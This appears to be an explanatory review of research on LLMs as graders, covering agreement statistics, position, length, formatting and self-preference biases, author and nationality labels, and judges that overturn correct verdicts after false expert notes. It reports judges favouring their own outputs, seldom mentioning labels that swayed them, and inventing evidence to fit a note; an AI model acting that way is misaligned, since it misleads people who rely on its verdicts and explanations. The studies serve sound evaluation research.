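| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 (5) | 0.283 (20) | 0.769 (17) | 0.954 | 0.057 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.437 (14) | 0.578 (12) | 0.817 (13) | 0.988 | 0.125 |
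| Qwen 3 8B | 0.406 (18) | 0.289 (19) | 0.616 (21) | 0.992 | 0.192 |

The judges' rankings varied widely between benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 5th on MT-Bench to 20th on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 rose from 17th to 5th. Eleven of the 21 judges moved by at least four places between two of the benchmarks.

Part of the reason is that the judges' kappa scores on MT-Bench are all close together, so a difference of one or two hundredths can change a judge's rank by several places. The study gives no margins of error, and some of the smaller moves may be chance, but Llama's fall is too large to be chance. MT-Bench measures agreement with people's preferences, while JudgeBench measures whether the judge can spot the correct answer, and Llama was much better at the first than the second.

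Norman and colleagues also turned off or limited step-by-step reasoning in several models to keep the conditions comparable. Those models might do better as judges in normal use.

### Why exact match and kappa differ so much

On MT-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro had an exact match of 0.849 but a kappa of 0.511. Norman and colleagues attribute such gaps to chance agreement, which they say is higher when the labels are balanced, but the formula for kappa doesn't support this.

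MT-Bench's labels are that the first answer is better, the second is better, or they tie. If all three are equally common, chance agreement is one third, and an agreement of 0.849 gives a kappa of (0.849 − 0.333)/0.667 = 0.77. Correcting for chance then explains only about 8 points of the 34-point gap between agreement and kappa. Balanced labels make chance agreement lower, as the example of the doctor showed. To bring kappa down to 0.511, chance agreement would have to be 0.69, and the judge and the humans would each have to choose the same one of the three labels about 82% of the time.

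Most of the remaining gap probably comes from ties. When Norman and colleagues calculated exact match, they left out every comparison that the human raters had called a tie, but they seem to have included those comparisons in kappa. Zheng and colleagues, who created MT-Bench, found that GPT-4 agreed with human experts 85% of the time without ties and 66% with them. If chance agreement is one third, 66% gives a kappa of 0.49, well within the range that Norman and colleagues found.

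LLM judges do worse in these comparisons because they seldom declare a tie. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), a test of ways to evaluate chatbot replies, GPT-4.1 declared a tie in only 4.25% of single-turn comparisons. Suppose human raters call a tie in 15% of comparisons and a judge never does. If the judge matches the raters on 84.9% of the rest, they agree on 72% of all comparisons. Chance agreement is 42.5%, assuming that neither the raters nor the judge favor the first or second answer, so kappa is 0.52, close to the reported 0.511.

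The rule for counting ties can change the agreement rate even more than this. In *Single- vs. Dual-Prompt Dialogue Generation with LLMs for Job Interviews* (2025), two LLM judges gave the same verdict on 30.5% of one group of comparisons. Counting a tie from either judge as agreement raised the figure to 86.5%.

RewardBench can be used to check this explanation, because each of its pairs has a preferred answer and shuffling puts that answer first about half the time. Chance correction alone predicts an average gap of about 9 points on RewardBench, and the actual gap was about 10, so the explanation works when there are no human ties.

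An exact match of 85% overstates how well a judge agrees with people, largely because it leaves out the comparisons that people found too close to call. But a judge with a kappa of about 0.5 is not much worse than a person on this benchmark. With ties included, Zheng and colleagues' human experts agreed with one another 63% of the time on the first question of each conversation and 67% on the second. If chance agreement is again one third, those figures give kappas of about 0.45 and 0.50.

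### Repeatable but wrong

Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeat reliability of the 17 judges that Norman and colleagues tested for it, and the largest position bias of all 21 judges. Its position bias of 0.192 means that answers in one position won about 69% of the time, even though each answer appeared equally often in both positions. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed a milder version of the same pattern. The imaginary judge that always picks the first answer would also combine high repeatability with large position bias, so the pattern is to be expected, although Norman and colleagues call it a paradox. Claude Opus 4.6 was also highly repeatable but had almost no position bias, so an evaluator can't tell from high repeatability whether a judge has a position bias.

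A judge can have a low position bias score even when answer order affects its verdicts, because favoring the first answer on some pairs cancels out favoring the second on others. MiniMax M2.7 had a position bias of only 0.020, yet 18% of its verdicts on MT-Bench changed when the answers swapped places. Some of those changes were noise, since its verdicts were also among the least repeatable.

For length bias, Norman and colleagues measured the correlation between a judge's verdicts and the difference in length between the two answers. It was about 0.01 or less for every judge, far below the effects reported in studies of older models. They warn that they used only one prompt and one way of measuring length. A correlation near zero also doesn't prove that a judge treats length fairly, because if longer answers tend to be better, an accurate judge should favor them somewhat.

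Tiwari found a wide gap between how consistently judges repeat their own scores and how well they agree with people. GPT-2, a very small language model, wrote 300 responses to 100 questions. Nine human raters scored each response from 0 to 100, and two small judge models, run locally, scored each one three times.

| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
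| Correlation with human average | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average error, in points | 27.7 | 18.6 |
| Average score minus human average | +23.0 | +9.5 |

LLaMA-3-8B was the more consistent judge but also the less accurate one, if we take the human average as the standard. Its three scores for the same response typically varied by a fraction of a point, but its average score was 23 points above the human average.

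The two judges also correlated more strongly with each other (0.531) than either did with the human raters, so comparing them only with each other would have made them look better than they were. Both models are small and old, and GPT-2's answers are much worse than a modern chatbot's, so the size of the gap may not carry over to current systems.

### How many human raters does each item need?

Human raters cost money, so an evaluator with a fixed budget has to choose between more outputs and more raters for each. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, compare this choice to reviewing a restaurant. You could ask 1,000 people to try one meal each, or ask 20 people to try the same 50 meals. Most AI researchers use one to five raters per item.

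In *Forest vs Tree*, a study from Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) simulated the choice. They gave each item its own mix of opinion, such as 70% "toxic" and 30% "not toxic", based on one of five real sets of human ratings. Model A answers like a randomly chosen human rater. Model B does the same 70% of the time but otherwise draws its answer from an unrelated mix, so A is better by design. They then varied the number of items and raters and checked whether the evaluation reliably distinguished A from B.

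The best split depended on what the evaluator measured. For matching the raters' most common label, one or two raters per item worked best for four of the five sets of ratings, with total budgets of 250 to 2,500 ratings. Each added item is another chance for the models to differ, while an added rater only makes an existing item's label more reliable. Taking the most common of many answers also hides B's errors. In one simulation with 2,500 ratings, A came out ahead 86% of the time with one rater on each of 2,500 items, but only 41% of the time with 100 raters on each of 25.

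Matching the whole spread of opinion required many more raters. Total variation measures this match by adding up, over all labels, the differences between the share of humans who chose a label and the share of the model's answers that did. It worked best with 40 to 240 raters per item, and no dataset needed more than 1,000 ratings in total. The measure suits cases of rating indeterminacy, where more than one rating can be reasonable.

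Korn and Welty conclude that three to five raters are often too few and that evaluators often need more than ten. That is good advice for measuring the spread of opinion, but the study's own results don't support it for the most common label. Even for the spread, Pandita and colleagues found that one to eight raters per item worked best when they looked for the narrowest margin of error instead of the clearest difference between A and B.

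The extreme splits are also hard to use. For the toxicity ratings, a budget of 1,000 ratings with 120 raters per item covers only eight comments, which could hardly represent everything people post on a website. Pandita and colleagues didn't check their recommendations against new ratings because collecting them was beyond their budget.

The simulation also defines the better model as the one that answers more like the human raters, so adding raters can't correct a mistake they all share.

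## How can bias be detected when nobody knows the right score?

Kelly's idea is that many biases are failures to treat like cases alike, so evaluators can test a grader for them without an answer key. They change something that shouldn't affect the verdict, such as the order of two answers, and check whether the verdict changes. Each test assumes that the change is irrelevant to quality, which is much easier to defend for some changes than for others.

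### Swapping the order of two answers

Suppose an evaluator shows a judge 100 pairs of answers in both orders, which gives 200 verdicts. On 74 pairs the judge picks the same answer both times. On 20 it picks whichever answer comes first, and on 6 whichever comes second. The answer shown first wins once in each of the 74 pairs and twice in each of the 20, for a total of 114 wins out of 200, or 57%. An unbiased judge would pick it about 50% of the time, because every answer appears once in each position and good answers help both positions equally.

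The judge gave inconsistent verdicts on 26 pairs, but some of that may be noise. A judge that guesses on close pairs is as likely to pick the first answer twice as the second answer twice, so the evidence of bias is that the 26 pairs split 20 to 6 instead of about evenly.

The test assumes that position carries no information about quality. That is true if the evaluator sets the order at random, but not if the answers come from a search engine that lists the best ones first.

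Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, use a model that shows why swapping works. Leaving out its terms for features such as length, the log-odds that a judge picks the first answer are

$$\log\frac{P(\text{first})}{P(\text{second})} = q_{\text{first}} - q_{\text{second}} + \kappa$$

where q is an answer's quality and κ is the judge's preference for the first position. Swapping the answers reverses the sign of the quality difference but leaves κ alone, so adding the two log-odds gives 2κ. If a judge picks A 80% of the time when A is first, and B 40% of the time when B is first, the log-odds are 1.39 and −0.41. They add up to 0.98, so κ is 0.49, and the judge would pick the first of two equally good answers 62% of the time.

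Swapping the order of two answers can't isolate length bias, because it doesn't change their lengths. To isolate it, the evaluator has to present the same content at two lengths.

A simpler test of position bias is to show a judge the same answer twice, so that the only sensible verdict is a tie. Soumik (2026) tried this on five judges in *Judging the Judges*, a study mainly about nine ways of reducing bias. For each judge, the share of verdicts for the first copy and the share for the second differed by at most 4 percentage points. But Norman and colleagues found that when one of these judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared different answers, those in one position won 62.5% of the time. The test probably misses a bias that affects close calls, because a tie is the obvious verdict on identical answers.

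### Rewriting an answer and changing its format

To test for length bias, Xu and colleagues built answers to factual questions from a bank of true and false statements. They measured an answer's quality as its number of true statements minus its number of false ones. To some answers they added clauses that sounded authoritative but had no content. When two answers had equal content, GPT-4o-mini preferred the one with the added clauses every time. But it marked answers down for obvious filler, so it was responding to apparent substance, not length.

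This test assumes that the extra words don't help the reader. That assumption is reasonable when quality means the number of correct facts, but harder to defend for advice to someone whose friend is grieving, where an extra sentence can make a reply kinder without adding information.

Formatting raises the same problem. Soumik paired plain-prose answers with the same content in markdown, a simple code for headings, bullet points and bold type. The bias score is the share of verdicts favoring the markdown version minus the share favoring the plain one. It was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B, but only 0.10 for GPT-4o.

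Headings and bullet points can make an answer easier to read, so a preference for them isn't necessarily a bias. Soumik therefore asked two people to compare 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while four of the judges chose it for 73% to 97% of the same pairs. If these two people are typical, readability can't explain the gap between them and the judge at 97%, but the judge at 73% differed from them by only about five pairs.

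### Inserting a known defect

A judge that gives every answer a 4 would pass all these tests, because nothing changes its verdict. Evaluators therefore also need to make a change that should lower the verdict, such as inserting a serious mistake into a good answer, and check that it does. This test assumes that the change makes the answer worse, which people can often confirm even when they couldn't say what score either version deserves.

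Dev and colleagues combined both kinds of test in the Judge Reliability Harness, a software library from the research institute RAND. A language model rewrites an answer so that it clearly breaks the rubric, or changes only its layout, wording or length. A second model checks the result, and a person can accept, edit or reject it. They tried the library on four judges, but most benchmarks had only about ten outputs per test. The benchmarks include Persuade, which contains student essays scored from 1 to 6, and HarmBench and Fortress, where judges mostly decide whether a response is harmful or could assist misuse. The table shows how often verdicts matched the expected one, averaged over the four judges.

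| Change to the output | Persuade | HarmBench | Fortress |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (identical repeat) | 37.5% | 68.2% | 83.3% |
| Layout only (three tests) | 35.0–52.5% | 50.0–61.7% | 72.5–82.5% |
| Paraphrase | 60.0% | 71.7% | 57.5% |
| Longer version | 42.5% | 76.7% | 65.0% |
| Shorter version | 47.5% | – | 72.5% |
| Known defect | – | 63.3% | 50.0% |

The top row casts doubt on Dev and colleagues' conclusion that changes to layout disrupt judges more than changes to wording. On Persuade, judges matched the expected score for only 37.5% of unchanged essays, so 35% to 52.5% after a change of layout is no sign of harm. They also did better on paraphrased essays than on unchanged ones, which is hard to explain except by noise or the choice of expected scores. On Fortress, paraphrasing did more damage than changing the layout.

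One problem is that the library compares each verdict with an expected label, so a judge that disagrees with the label fails even if the change didn't affect its verdict. Comparing the judge's verdicts before and after the change would isolate the effect, and rerunning identical inputs would show how much the verdicts vary by chance.

The 50% for known defects on Fortress is about what guessing would achieve on a yes-or-no question, but with ten outputs per judge, a few rewrites that failed to create a real defect could account for much of the result. Such failures are a real risk, because in a separate test on records of AI agents at work, a person had to edit 14 of the 16 records meant to contain a violation. On the finished set, Claude Opus 4.5 missed 5 of the 16 violations, while Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 2 but wrongly flagged 4 of 16 acceptable records.

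### Twelve biases in eighteen judges

A judge that prefers an answer giving the square root of 36 as 7 has made an error. If it prefers that answer only after someone adds an impressive but irrelevant citation, it has a bias. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, built the JudgeBiasBench tests around this distinction.

For each of 12 biases, the study used 500 pairs of answers in which people had marked the better one. For seven biases, including those toward length, citations, attractive formatting and a confident tone, a language model rewrote the worse answer to add the feature and the better one to weaken or remove it. For two others, the answers stayed the same but a distraction was added to the prompt, such as a claim that 90% of people preferred the worse answer. The position test put the worse answer first in the order. The gender and race tests added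 a phrase such as "I am a woman" to the better answer.

Their measure counts only verdicts that were right to begin with:

$$\text{bias sensitivity rate} = \frac{\text{verdicts right before the change and wrong after it}}{\text{verdicts right before the change}}$$

If a judge gets 80 of 100 pairs right and the change makes 12 of those 80 verdicts wrong, its rate is 15%. Across the 18 judges, most of them now older models, the rate ranged from 10.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 42.4% for Prometheus-7B, a small model trained specifically for judging.

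Accurate judges weren't always robust. Two judges built on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model were reward models, which give an answer a score without an explanation. Both were right on 83% of the original pairs, but one had a bias sensitivity rate of 11.4% and the other 23.3%. Checking them only against human preferences would have missed this difference.

The rate leaves out verdicts that went from wrong to right, though. Across all the tests, 384 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's verdicts went from right to wrong, but 291 went from wrong to right, so its accuracy fell only from 83.9% to 81.8%. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the counts were 1,087 and 118, and accuracy fell from 69% to 48%. Claude's 10% rate therefore mostly reflects close calls that could go either way, while GPT-3.5-Turbo's 35% mostly reflects bias.

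Two assumptions behind the tests are also open to question. To remove pairs in which rewriting had changed the quality, Zhou and colleagues kept only those where Gemini 2.5 Pro still preferred the answer that people had preferred. But Gemini 2.5 Pro had the strongest preference for markdown of the judges in Soumik's tests, so this check may also have removed the pairs in which formatting was most misleading. In the gender and race tests, a judge might mark down an answer about decimals that begins "I am a woman" because the opening is irrelevant, regardless of the identity it mentions. A phrase of similar length about the weather would have been a useful control.

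### Measuring which graders are harsh

Severity is hard to detect by changing the output, because a harsh grader is harsh on every version. It shows up when several graders score the same outputs. A many-facet Rasch model, which educational testers use for this purpose, estimates the quality of each output and the severity of each grader together. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, applied one to 1,600 summaries of news articles. Eight people and 17 small LLM judges scored each summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. The model is

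$$\log\frac{P(\text{score } c+1)}{P(\text{score } c)} = \theta - \rho - \delta - \tau_c$$

Here θ is the summary's quality, ρ is the grader's severity, δ is how hard it is to score well on that criterion, and τ is how hard it is to get from one score to the next. Suppose a summary has a quality of 1, and δ and τ are both 0 for the step from 3 to 4. A grader with a severity of 0.5 has log-odds of 0.5, or a 62% chance, of choosing 4 over 3. A grader with a severity of 1.5 has log-odds of −0.5, or a 38% chance.

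If we add 1 to every grader's severity and 1 to every summary's quality, θ − ρ and every prediction stay the same, so we can't tell from the scores how harsh the graders are in absolute terms. Cong and colleagues followed the usual practice of setting the average severity to zero. A severity of zero therefore means only that a grader is as harsh as the panel's average.

Cong and colleagues fitted the model separately to the people and the LLM judges. The two sets of quality estimates correlated at only 0.37. The correlation rose to 0.69 when they compared the three expert raters with the seven largest models, so weaker graders accounted for much of the disagreement.

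They also looked at the gap between each score and the score the model predicted. A large gap means that the grader's general severity can't account for the score. People and LLM judges had large gaps in different places, with a correlation of about 0.1. LLM judges had large gaps more often when scoring consistency with the article, and people when scoring coherence. Adjusting for severity would therefore make the two panels' averages more comparable, but would leave many of their disagreements about particular summaries unresolved.

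### When a model grades its own answers

Self-preference is especially hard to detect because a model may favor its own answers when they are in fact better. A high win rate for those answers is therefore not enough to show bias.

One approach is to compare a judge's verdicts with those of independent judges. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) take the win rate a judge gives its own answers and subtract the win rate three unrelated models give them. When Qwen2.5-72B compared its own answers with those of Llama-3.1-70B, it gave its own a win rate of 52.3%. The independent judges gave them 54.5%, so by their standard Qwen slightly underrated its own answers, even though a win rate above half could look like mild favoritism.

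Their verdicts are used in place of correct answers, but they matched human choices on only 74 of 100 sampled pairs. Any bias they share with the judge being tested will also go undetected.

With this method, guessing by a weak judge can also look like self-preference. The tiny Qwen2.5-0.5B exceeded the independent figure by 41.7 percentage points, but guessing could explain a gap that large. A judge that can't tell good answers from bad will pick its own about half the time, so if its answers deserve to win 8% of the time, guessing alone produces an excess of 42 points.

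In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges favor their own answers. They took cases in which the judge's answer was worse than a competitor's, and replaced it with another model's answer that was also worse than the competitor's. If the judge is merely confused, it should choose each bad answer over the competitor's equally often. For mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, they used objective labels to determine which answers were wrong.

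On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama-3.1-8B gave its own wrong answers a 35.5% chance of winning. It gave other models' wrong answers almost exactly the same chance, so nearly all its apparent self-preference came from difficulty telling right answers from wrong ones. Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers a 62% chance and other models' wrong answers about 43%, which leaves 19 points of self-preference. Over 37,448 comparisons, accounting for how judges treat other models' wrong answers removed about 90% of the self-preference that earlier methods would have reported.

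A model might also choose its own wrong answer because it still judges that answer correct, whoever wrote it. Roytburg and colleagues checked this by using only replacements that gave the same wrong answer, and the results were similar but less precise. Some self-preference also remained in tasks such as translation and open-ended instructions, but other language models had decided which answers were worse in those tasks. When two answers both lose to the same competitor, one may also be much worse than the other.

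In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models judge selections of story elements rather than writing. Ten recent models each chose 20 elements from a list of 200, repeated this 30 times, and then scored all the selections from 1 to 7 without being told which model had made them. Seven scored their own selections higher on average. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated its selections among the best.

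After adjusting for the quality of each model's selections and the severity of each judge, Chae and colleagues found an average self-preference of 0.18 points. It fell to zero when they left out two judges that gave almost everything the same scores. A second analysis kept all ten judges, which avoids the risk of dropping judges to get a desired result, and let the effect vary between them. It also found no significant average effect, but it did find large differences between judges, so some may favor themselves while others do the opposite. Because the task has no right answer, both analyses measured quality by what the ten judges liked overall.

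They then told the judges who had made each selection, sometimes falsely. Selections labeled as the judge's own scored 0.43 points higher than those labeled as "another language model", and the true author made no difference. All ten judges showed this preference. This test is much cleaner because only the label changes. In a follow-up with research proposals scored from 1 to 10, labeling a proposal as the judge's own raised its overall score by 0.2 points but lowered its feasibility score by 0.1. Evaluators can avoid the effect by leaving the label out, though that is awkward when a model is revising its own draft and the prompt identifies it as such.

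### Why studies disagree about length bias

Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdicts in any of their 21 judges. Soumik tested five of the same models on 50 pairs, each containing an answer and a padded version that was on average 2.8 times as long. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one.

| Judge | Correlation of length with verdict (Norman and colleagues) | Bias score on padded pairs (Soumik) |
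|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.001 | +0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.003 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.001 | +0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 0.003 | −0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.004 | −0.12 |

The two columns measure different things. The correlation comes from ordinary pairs of answers, which differ in quality as well as length. Suppose a judge compares 1,000 such pairs. In 100 of them the answers are equally good, and it always picks the longer one. In the other 900 it correctly picks the better answer, which happens to be the longer one 400 times. Longer answers then win 500 of the 1,000 comparisons and the correlation is about zero, even though length decides every comparison between equally good answers. The answers in a padded pair are always close in quality, so these pairs reveal the bias but exaggerate its effect on everyday grading.

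GPT-4o-mini treated elaboration and filler so differently that a study that lengthens answers with filler could report the opposite bias from one that adds elaboration. Soumik also included 25 pairs in which the shorter answer was a full answer cut off partway. All five judges correctly preferred the complete version at least 88% of the time.

Other researchers measure length bias against known right verdicts. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) takes a judge's accuracy when the longer answer is right and subtracts its accuracy when the shorter one is. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) takes the cases where the model and people disagreed and compares how often each chose the longer answer. By that measure, GPT-4o seemed to favor longer answers, whereas Soumik found it neutral.

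The bias also varies by judge. Among the 15 judges that Xu and colleagues tested, it was strong in cheap models and absent in the most capable ones. In JudgeBiasBench, where the longer answer is also the worse one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reversed 11% of its correct verdicts because of length, while Auto-J, an older model trained for judging, reversed 74%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's high score on Soumik's padded pairs doesn't fit the rule that capable judges are immune, but the tasks may explain it. Most of Xu and colleagues' answers differed in how many facts they got right, which gave a capable judge something better than length to go on, whereas Soumik's pairs differed in almost nothing but length.

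## How do prior expectations change the scores that people and LLM judges give?

Graders' verdicts can depend on what they learned before reading, such as who wrote the answer or how good the author is supposed to be. Researchers test for this by keeping the text the same and changing its accompanying description. Graders also bring their own beliefs about the subject, which are harder to control.

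### Chatbots with a flattering introduction

In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), Morabito, McDonald and colleagues gave each of 162 people one of six chatbots to work with. Three were GPT models from OpenAI and three were Claude models from Anthropic, ranging from weak to strong. Each participant first saw a web page giving a chatbot's name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. A third of the participants read about the model they really had. Another third were "oversold", meaning they read about a stronger model from the same company. The rest were "undersold" and read about a weaker one.

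Participants then worked on three tasks, with instructions to spend at least five minutes on each. They had the chatbot reproduce a target picture, wrote a message applying for a sales job, and turned sets of initials into funny phrases. Before and after the session, they rated the chatbot's usefulness and ease of use from 1 to 5 and its intelligence from 1 to 7. After each task, they reported whether the chatbot had fallen short of, met or exceeded their expectations. GPT-5 scored the finished work against a rubric.

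Before using the chatbot, participants who read a description that oversold it rated its usefulness at 4.21 and its intelligence at 5.46 on average, compared with 3.96 and 4.79 among those whose description undersold it. Working with the chatbot narrowed these gaps but didn't close them. The description had no detectable effect on the quality of participants' work, which depended on the model they actually used.

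Morabito and colleagues then looked at what predicted the change in each person's ratings over the session. In the table, 0.5 means that people one standard deviation higher on the predictor changed their rating by half a standard deviation more.

| Predictor | Change in usefulness rating | Change in intelligence rating |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the finished work | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| Chatbot met expectations | 0.47 | 0.50 |
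| Gain in confidence at the tasks | 0.47 | 0.36 |

Part of this contrast follows from the questions themselves, because saying that a chatbot beat your expectations is almost the same as saying that your opinion of it went up. Morabito and colleagues reply that the two questions used different scales at different times, and they regard confidence as a fully independent check. But the confidence items were about how well people had done "using the chatbot", so they also partly measure opinions of the chatbot. The quality figures have a margin of error of about ±0.15, so a modest effect is still possible.

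The quality scores also depend on how well GPT-5 judges quality. To check this, three people scored 54 submissions from each task without knowing which chatbot had helped, what the participant had read, or what GPT-5 had decided. On average, two human raters' scores correlated at 0.298, and GPT-5's scores correlated with the average human score at 0.301. Morabito and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another.

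That comparison favors the judge, because an average of three raters is less noisy than a single rater and so easier to match. If two raters correlate at r, a fourth rater of the same kind should correlate with the average of the other three at r√(3/(1 + 2r)). The last column shows this value.

| Task | Two human raters | GPT-5 and the human average | Expected for a fourth human |
|---|---|---|---|
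| Picture | 0.387 | 0.575 | 0.50 |
| Job message | 0.280 | 0.171 | 0.39 |
| Funny phrases | 0.226 | 0.156 | 0.32 |
| Average | 0.298 | 0.301 | 0.41 |

GPT-5 judged the picture task, which had a target to compare with, at least as well as a person, but apparently did worse on the two open-ended tasks. With 54 submissions per task, each correlation is uncertain by more than 0.2 either way. GPT-5 picked up real differences, since its scores rose by 0.44 standard deviations for each step up in the strength of the chatbot's model. But noise in a measure of quality makes quality look less important than it is, so the near-zero figures don't prove that people ignored how well the chatbot worked.

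The experiment shows that a description can shift ratings and that working through three tasks with the chatbot may not undo the shift. Morabito and colleagues also argue that the votes behind public chatbot rankings measure expectations at least as much as the models. The experiment supports this claim less directly, because its participants filled in questionnaires about one named chatbot, whereas voters on Chatbot Arena compare two answers before they see the models' names.

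In two experiments with 1,260 participants, Sun, Dillion and colleagues (2026, *From Expectation to Evaluation*) found that both people and LLMs rated suggestions of equal quality more favorably when led to expect more.

### The same text under different names

The French writer Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* tells one story about a bus passenger in 99 styles. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, had GPT-4 write its own version of the story in 30 of those styles. They asked 556 people and 13 LLM judges whether GPT-4's version or an English translation of Queneau's better matched each style. Some saw no authors' names, some saw the correct names, and some saw the names swapped, so that GPT-4's text was labelled as Queneau's. The table shows how often each group chose GPT-4's version.

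| Labels | People | LLM judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

People's choices shifted by 13.7 percentage points between correct and swapped labels, and LLM judges' choices shifted by 34.3. Compared with no labels, correct labels reduced the preference for GPT-4 by about 8 points among people and 20 among LLM judges.

Queneau is a famous author, so his name may have signaled prestige as well as human authorship. Haverals and Martin therefore repeated the test on LLM judges with the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and again with "an award-winning AI" against "a human". The shifts were similar in size. They didn't repeat the test with people, so Queneau's fame may explain some of the effect on human judges. In a larger experiment, 14 LLMs judged versions that all 14 had written, and swapping the labels moved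 their choices by 25.8 points.

Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, got nearly the opposite result. They showed 505 people 32 comments on news stories, half of which contained a logical fallacy, and asked them to rate each comment's logical accuracy from 1 to 5. Each person saw either the same label on every comment, such as "written by human" or "written by AI", or no label at all. Three LLMs rated the same comments under the same labels.

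People rated fallacious comments 2.40 on average without a label, 2.53 when they were labeled as written by an AI, and 3.35 when they were labeled as written by a human. Sound comments averaged about 3.84 whatever the label. The human label therefore reduced the gap between good and bad reasoning to about half a point, from about 1.4 points without a label. The LLMs' ratings barely changed with the label.

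The LLMs weren't necessarily better graders, though. The gap between their scores for sound and fallacious comments was 1.24 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.70 for GPT-5.2 and 0.66 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. By this rough measure, people who saw no labels distinguished good reasoning from bad better than any of the three models, and people who saw a human byline did worse than all of them.

Differences in design may explain why labels swayed LLM judges so much in one study and so little in the other. Haverals and Martin showed both labels side by side and forced a choice between passages that were about equally good, so a slight preference for human authors could decide the verdict. Nahar and colleagues asked for a separate score for each comment, which the same preference would change only a little. Logic also gives a grader more to go on than literary style does. The two studies used different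 models as well, so we can't tell from them whether labels bias people or LLMs more in general.

*The Silent Judge* (2025) suggests that the effect of author labels depends on the texts being judged, even when the judge and the labels stay the same. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash compared 100 pairs from each of two collections, one of explanations and one of stories. On one collection, Gemini chose the first text 83% of the time when it was labeled as human-written and the second as LLM-written, but 61% when the labels were swapped. On the other collection, the same swap changed that rate by only 6 percentage points. Overall, both judges favored texts labeled as written by experts, followed by those credited to other humans, LLMs and unknown authors. They also hardly ever mentioned the labels when explaining their verdicts, according to *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), so reading a judge's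 explanation is a poor way to find this bias.

Telling an LLM judge the nationality of a text's source can also change its score. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four LLMs write 4,800 statements on 24 contested topics. The same four then rated how far they agreed with each statement, from 0 to 100%, under ten descriptions of its source, giving 192,000 ratings. Without a source, average agreement was above 90%. Attributing the statements to "a person from China" lowered agreement in all four models. The drop was largest for the Chinese model Deepseek Reasoner, at about 6 points overall and 24 on international politics, where Grok 2 dropped 14 points and OpenAI's o3-mini dropped under 3.

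Deepseek gave one statement supporting Taiwan's independence an agreement score of 85% when it was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China". Its reasoning was that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China principle, but that expectation has no bearing on whether the statement is right. The direction of the effect varied with the topic. On the war in Gaza, Deepseek gave slightly higher agreement scores to statements attributed to Chinese people.

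### A note from an earlier reviewer

Graders often see someone else's opinion along with the work. For example, an LLM judge checking a computer task may see a note from a person or a cheaper model that has already looked at it. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), Brown, Pahwa and colleagues tested judges that could run code, query databases and inspect files, using tasks where automatic checks had established whether the work succeeded.

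Each judge first gave a verdict without a note, then gave another after seeing a note that said a domain expert had confidently reached the opposite conclusion. Across four judges and five sets of tasks, the false notes overturned up to 40% of initially correct verdicts. Even a note from someone who admitted to only skimming the work reversed about one in ten.

In one case the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had been moved successfully, but still failed the work because the expert had. Brown and colleagues used another LLM to classify such reversals. It classified 67% to 75% of the two Claude judges' reversals as this kind, in which the judge investigates, reaches the right conclusion and then defers. The smaller judges more often stopped looking too early or invented evidence for the note's conclusion.

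The Claude judges reversed their verdicts more often when they investigated for longer. Brown and colleagues present this as a sign that effort doesn't protect a judge, but harder tasks probably take longer and leave more room for doubt, so the extra effort may not have caused the reversals.

People can be influenced in a similar way. The University of New Hampshire's *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* describes a 2024 experiment by Agudo and colleagues in which people who saw a machine's assessment before forming their own usually went along with it, even when it was wrong. If an organization has people check an LLM judge this way, they may repeat the judge's verdicts, including its mistakes.

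### When the judge already has an answer

Some prior assumptions come from the grader's knowledge of the subject. If we ask an LLM judge a question directly, we can treat its answer as its belief. If that belief is wrong, the judge may mark down correct answers because they differ from it.

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, had finance-trained analysts mark 1,200 chatbot responses to questions in mathematics, reasoning and business as correct or incorrect. They compared these verdicts with those of five LLM judges, separating questions each judge could answer itself from those it couldn't. GPT-4o's agreement with the analysts was 0.46 (1 is perfect agreement) on questions it could answer and 0.21 on the rest. For Phi-4, a smaller model, the figures were 0.48 and 0.07.

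Hard questions are probably harder for everyone to grade, so the judges' false beliefs may not explain the whole drop. But an overall agreement figure wouldn't show the drop, and the questions a judge can't answer are often the ones an evaluator most needs help with.

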